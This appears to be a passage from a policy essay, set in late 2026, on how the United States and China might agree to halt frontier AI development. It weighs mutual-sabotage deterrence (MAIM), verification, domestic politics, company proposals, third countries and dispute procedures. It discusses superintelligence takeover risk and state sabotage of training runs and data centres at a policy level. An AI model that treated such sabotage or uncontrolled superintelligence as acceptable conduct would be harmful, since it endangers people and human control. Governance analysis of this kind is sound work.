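A halt that also stopped the production of AI chips would need far fewer of these measures, because there would be no new data centres to destroy. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories at first and letting capabilities grow slowly through better methods. Codes held by rivals could still enforce a halt on existing chips, if engineers could add the codes to them. Using the codes would then take away AI services that people already had, and that loss might be small enough for the threat to be believable.

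### Sabotage without an agreement

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a threat that needs no treaty and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expect a state to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give a rival dominance. The state might begin by secretly degrading a training run and could go as far as attacking data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, none should try for dominance.

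Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the idea, say the clearest trigger for sabotage would be AI research that runs entirely without people. They think states could disrupt such a project because large data centres are hard to put underground, laboratories have poor security, and chips come through fragile supply chains. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the scheme as limiting AI at home while using threats of sabotage to make rivals do the same. Fear of sabotage would then keep a halt or slowdown in place, and each state would decide for itself when its rival had gone too far.

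MAIM could put pressure on the leader as well as the follower. If Beijing could reliably wreck an American attempt at superintelligence, Washington would gain less from racing and might prefer to halt. China would not have to catch up in AI to have this influence.

Several critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of escaping sabotage and winning a prize worth 100, and would lose 10 if it failed. Its expected gain is 10 and its expected loss is 9, so it should try. The threat works only if sabotage is more reliable or more damaging than in this example. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still slow a determined state, force it to spend money on protection, and steer it towards less dangerous methods.

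In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They question whether states could count on retaliation or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because its aim is to stop a project before it succeeds, not to avenge an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

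A state also has to know what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns of two kinds of error. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence. They might also miss a more efficient method that needed few chips, just as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials in January 2025.

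Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a dangerous project, and spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the project existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is only about 32%. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a country that had no such project. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race, since states would fear each other's AI whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM.

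Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM can deter only leaders who already believe in it, and that one important person may not. They also expect MAIM to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers build dangerous AI with less equipment for a rival to attack.

### Does fear of sabotage lead to agreement or to secrecy?

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage could lead to cooperation because states would rather be able to see and influence each other's projects than live with constant emergencies. They also think states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. On this view, a state able to wreck a rival's project can risk signing an agreement with that rival.

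Arnold expects states to hide their progress instead. Each would have a strong reason to tighten security, hunt for spies and spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it was. If a state thought its rival might soon attack, it might attack first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, points out that laboratories' security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. No country is likely to keep its security at that level on purpose. MIRI, which favours a coordinated halt, rates the risk of war as low under such a halt and high under mutual sabotage.

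China has faced threats of this kind before. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that the United States should not attack the programme alone, and China tested its first bomb the next month. After border clashes in 1969, Soviet officials hinted that they might strike Chinese nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks that autumn, but it also put its forces on alert, moved leaders out of Beijing and continued building nuclear weapons.

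The Soviet threat therefore got China to negotiate but not to give up its nuclear programme. Weaker states have responded to actual attacks by hiding more of their nuclear work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a much larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors after the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

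These precedents suggest that threats of force could help start talks about a halt but would make the halt harder to verify. Verifying a halt requires governments to declare where their chips are, and a government that fears attack has good reason not to. Fear could also make a rival hurry, since a state that expected sabotage next year would want to finish before then.

### Promising to stop

The United States has a poor record of sparing adversaries that complied. It left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. *Introducing Plan A* cites the agreement as a warning that such deals can collapse quickly. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that disarmament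 had left Libya open to attack. A Chinese official who studied these cases might estimate s, the chance of suffering the penalty despite complying, at well above one half.

For chip controls, Washington could lower that chance by stating exactly what China had to do and which restrictions would end when it did. It would have to keep these restrictions separate from those it imposed for other reasons, such as military security, or each new rule would look like a broken promise. A trade threat is easier to limit this way, because Washington can leave existing trade alone as long as China complies.

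A promise not to sabotage is harder to believe, since a state can attack secretly and deny it. The MIRI agenda asks whether credible commitments not to attack, or a share in the benefits of AI, could turn mutual sabotage into a verified agreement. Each government could promise not to interfere with any data centre that the other has declared and opened to inspectors, while keeping the right to act against hidden ones. A declared site would then be safer than a hidden one, but declaring it would also show the rival where to strike. Beijing would therefore have reason to declare its data centres a few at a time and see whether any were sabotaged.

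## Who else has to agree, at home and abroad?

If an American president and Xi Jinping agreed to halt AI development, others could still undo the agreement. Congress might refuse to give China what the president had promised, Chinese ministries might keep foreign inspectors out, or a third country might take over the work.

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a two-level game. A leader negotiates with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the legislators, officials, companies and voters at home whose support the deal needs. A country's win-set is Putnam's term for the deals that could win enough support at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

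In the earlier example of a leader paying a follower to halt, any bargain had to fall between 10 and 20. If Congress will approve no more than 14 and Chinese officials will accept no less than 12, the range shrinks to between 12 and 14. If Congress stopped at 11, there would be no deal, even if both leaders wanted one. But opposition at home can also strengthen a negotiator. If Beijing asks for 14 and the president can show that Congress will never go above 13, Beijing has to choose between 13 and no deal.

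The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting long-range nuclear weapons, partly for domestic reasons. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but it faced strong opposition in the Senate. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote. The Senate never voted, though both countries largely kept to the limits until 1986.

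A leader also has to want a deal, because nobody else can negotiate one. At the end of 2026, many Americans, including some who build AI, want limits on it, but their president does not.

### The president and his advisers

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September, Trump dismissed the danger of an AI takeover as a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and blamed the backlash on a conspiracy that pleased only China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Later that month, he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but did not promise to limit what they build. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that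 Trump said at the signing there would probably not be "a second place" in the race.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, argued that China would overtake the United States if Congress imposed a moratorium. This argument against stopping alone would be much weaker if China stopped too, so Johnson's position leaves room for a joint halt that inspectors could check.

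David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, is harder to satisfy. In June he warned that America led by only six to nine months and could lose that lead if it regulated too much (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and suggested that they really feared lawsuits over cyberattacks. In late November he called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies, not start-ups, can afford to follow.

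A company can slow down without permission, as Sacks says, but its competitors would not have to follow, and an agreement among the companies might break antitrust law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that almost as much risk would remain if one major developer refused to join.

Trump's officials do not all agree with him. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* describes a continuing conflict between those who want stronger safety measures and those who fear that regulation would stifle innovation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted that Trump also sees the industry as an engine of the stock market. Halting development would threaten the share prices of companies that have spent hundreds of billions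 of dollars on data centres, so even an administration that feared AI would have a strong reason to delay a halt.

### What the companies ask for

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The signatories wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. People can support having that option without agreeing on whether to use it.

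Amodei asked for more on 30 November. He proposed that American law require:

- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally;
- independent tests, with a government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators inside the companies;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they make their models more capable.

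The safety thresholds come closest to a halt, because the government could stop companies from training stronger models for as long as safeguards failed to improve. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law, which suggests that a company expects to lose a lot by waiting when its competitors do not.

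On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) adds that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

Critics doubt that the companies will lobby for what they propose. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when a catastrophe was imminent. Researchers at the AI Futures Project object to the approach itself, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. They say nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could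 let companies continue with official backing.

### How China became an argument against regulation

For years, American technology companies have pointed to China when arguing against domestic rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer found that OpenAI's advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

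Some of the people who make this argument believe it, and China is a real competitor. But the Californian bill would have required safety precautions, including tests of the most powerful models before release, and it is hard to see how these would have made America lose its lead. The argument also persists now that some companies no longer need it. Brockman, who now wants shared limits, helped to found a political fund in 2025 that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain superiority in AI. Politicians who accepted the argument then can now use it against the limits he wants.

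The same language affects politics in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. What one government says to its own voters can shrink the other country's win-set, the kind of effect Putnam called "reverberation".

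### Voters and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

These results are weak evidence of support for a halt. The wording combines AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people who mainly dislike the noise or the electricity bills, and some voters may have wanted more data centres. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project had a more direct question. Eighty percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even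 if that meant fewer rules. But that question did not mention China's progress either, and accepting slower development is far from supporting a halt.

Several bills would go further than anything the White House supports. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. A bipartisan bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would place government auditors in labs and create a federal "kill switch" for emergencies.

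Any such law has to survive Trump's veto, as the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* points out. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. A formal treaty with China would also need about 11 Republican votes in the Senate. A president could avoid the Senate vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president could leave it as easily as Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

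Cato, a libertarian think tank, also objects that a government that can shut down dangerous models can shut down models whose output it dislikes. A halt would require that power over every frontier developer, so Americans who distrust the president might oppose a halt even if they feared AI. Clear limits on compute would leave less room for abuse than a general power to decide which models are dangerous.

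The new Congress may also make a deal with China harder to reach. A scandal over Nvidia's chip sales has led members of both parties to demand tighter export controls, so Congress could become more willing to restrict American companies and less willing to offer the concession Beijing has asked for most often. In the numerical example, the president would find it easier to halt at home, but Congress might lower the most he could offer China from 14 to 11.

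### Who would lose from a halt in China?

Xi and the Communist Party's top leaders decide China's overall direction, but several ministries shape AI policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The national AI+ plan aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

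The planners might therefore lose little at first, since existing models would stay in use. They would lose more over time, because they expect better AI to help with slow growth and an ageing population.

Other groups would probably lose sooner:

- Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu compete by building stronger models. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors, who expect growth.
- Huawei and other chipmakers would suffer if the agreement also capped chip production. So would the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which promotes Chinese alternatives to American chips.
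- Cities and provinces have subsidised computing centres and AI companies. They could rent the centres to people using existing models, but might not find enough customers.
- The security services and the army would have to let foreigners into sensitive sites.

The Ministry of State Security might be divided. Its minister warned in September that AI could threaten the party's hold on power, so the ministry has a reason to want limits. But it also has the strongest reason to keep American inspectors out.

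Xi can overrule a ministry more easily than an American president can overrule Congress, but local officials and companies do not always obey. China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The University of Cambridge estimated that the country's share of world mining fell almost to zero that summer and returned to about a fifth by September, as miners worked in secret. Miners can spread their machines across many small sites, which is much harder for a company training a frontier model. Still, Beijing might sincerely agree to a halt and fail to enforce it fully. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and it would look the same as cheating to Washington.

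Scott Singer, Leicht's co-author, attributes Beijing's opposition to a slowdown largely to the rivalry with Washington, and thinks Beijing's position could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Those companies have the most to lose from a halt, so a warning from them would be unusually persuasive to the ministries.

### Would other countries follow?

A halt that covered only the United States and China would not last long. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest country would reach the present frontier in a couple of years. But they think the two powers could persuade nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, by threatening sanctions.

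The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports this claim. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of it together, it opened for signature in 1968, and almost every country eventually joined. American pressure also stopped secret nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan, now two of the main chipmaking economies. But France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left in 2003, and all four now have nuclear weapons. A similar number of holdouts would be much worse for an AI halt, since one uncontrolled superintelligence could endanger every country.

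AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear weapons, because a new competitor would need chips that few places can make. Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, South Korean companies make much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. These places depend on America for much of their security. In January 2023, three months after America restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose similar limits.

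A halt would require more of them. Taiwan could lose some of its largest chip orders, and it might fear that America would have less reason to defend it if America needed its chips less. Beijing would also object to Taiwan signing as a state, so Washington might have to negotiate separately with Taiwan and its chipmakers.

Allies might dislike how the agreement is run. Scher and colleagues would begin with an executive council of only the United States and China, so that it can act quickly, and add other powerful states later. Without seats, Japan or France would have to obey rules that China could change and they could not. Offering them seats would make joining more attractive but slow the council's decisions.

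The United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in May 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, about 770 H100 chips could exceed the draft agreement's training limit in a month, and many countries have that many. A run 500 times larger than the limit would need about 64,000 of them for six months. Few countries outside the two powers could assemble that many without other governments noticing. The Gulf states are the most likely new hosts for such a run because they have money, cheap energy and large data centres under construction, but they buy their best chips from American companies.

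### Money and researchers that leave

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, doubts that a halt between two countries could contain the industry. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause* quotes him asking whether Washington would need capital controls to stop Americans from financing laboratories and chip factories elsewhere, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. He notes that such controls are common in autocracies.

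Milder versions of both could build on existing American law. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred or required notice of some American investments in Chinese AI and chip companies, while leaving most other foreign investment alone. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, and many left jobs there as a result, though they kept their passports. Washington could extend both rules to frontier AI work in any country outside the agreement.

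These rules would not reach everyone, because many researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens who could go home and work there legally. China might control its own experts more strictly. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

Finally, Ball asks whether the agreement should include every country that could host large data centres. That would answer most of his other objections, because there would be nowhere to continue the work. But the agreement would then depend more on persuading third countries, and the last one to join might be able to demand large concessions.

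### Could middle powers begin?

Some campaigners want other countries to act before the United States and China do. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers, influential countries weaker than a superpower, form a coalition against superintelligence. The coalition would put more pressure on countries outside it as it grew.

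Earlier coalitions have mostly failed to bind the great powers. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and more than 120 non-nuclear states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Ireland proposed the idea for the more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty at the United Nations in 1958, and the superpowers took it up because it suited them.

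A coalition on AI could have more power if it included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because neither superpower can easily replace what they supply. But these countries would have to threaten their main protector and one of their largest customers. They are more likely to use their position to win a place in an agreement Washington already wants than to force Washington into one.

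Britain has chosen a milder approach. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that people must always control AI, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it, according to Axios. Burnham's office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

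Xi already uses almost the same words about human control, so China might sign. Disclosing incidents could also give governments evidence about dangers in each other's laboratories. But the announced subjects do not include a limit on how capable AI may become. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he disliked. Its members include the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan, the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates. Britain would therefore have to win over some of the most important suppliers and possible hosts separately.

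### Who decides once the deal exists?

Governments that joined a halt would have to keep making decisions together. A critic of the AI Futures Project complains that the project's proposed slowdown, Plan A, gives them no procedure for doing so. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds signs in 2031 that AI could keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

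The critic argues that agreements normally exist to replace such contests of strength with rules. Two countries that could each destroy the other's data centres would want to know how they would settle disputes before resorting to that. The critic also suspects that the gap is deliberate, because neither country would accept a tie-breaking rule that favoured the other. One of the plan's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race.

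The critic's example of a better system is the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes. But written rules help only while the strongest members want them to work. The WTO procedure broke down in part because the United States blocked new appeals judges, and the appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials met regularly and in private to discuss suspected violations of their arms agreements. It had no judge or casting vote. It settled some technical questions but could not resolve the argument over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar had broken the ABM Treaty. A similar commission could start work before a halt and handle small disputes, which would leave fewer for the presidents.

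A halt needs fewer joint decisions than Plan A because governments would ban large training runs instead of judging each new method. They would still have to update the limit as algorithms improved and decide which research to forbid. They would also have to settle who decides that a halt can end, and by what measure, another question Ball raises. A 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people would allow superintelligence only with strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether that consensus exists.

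Requiring both governments to agree would prevent some mistakes. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly declaring AI safe, and their mistakes were independent, both would make that mistake only 4% of the time. But if each had an 80% chance of recognising a real solution, both would recognise it only 64% of the time. In practice their mistakes would not be independent, because they would read the same research and feel the same pressure to resume.

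A joint decision would also give each government a veto, which it could use for reasons unrelated to safety. Washington might prolong a halt to preserve its lead, or Beijing might prolong one to give its chipmakers time to catch up. A fixed term that both must renew would remove the veto, but either government could then restart the race by letting the term expire. The two countries could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance which tests a model must pass and having scientists from several other countries run them.
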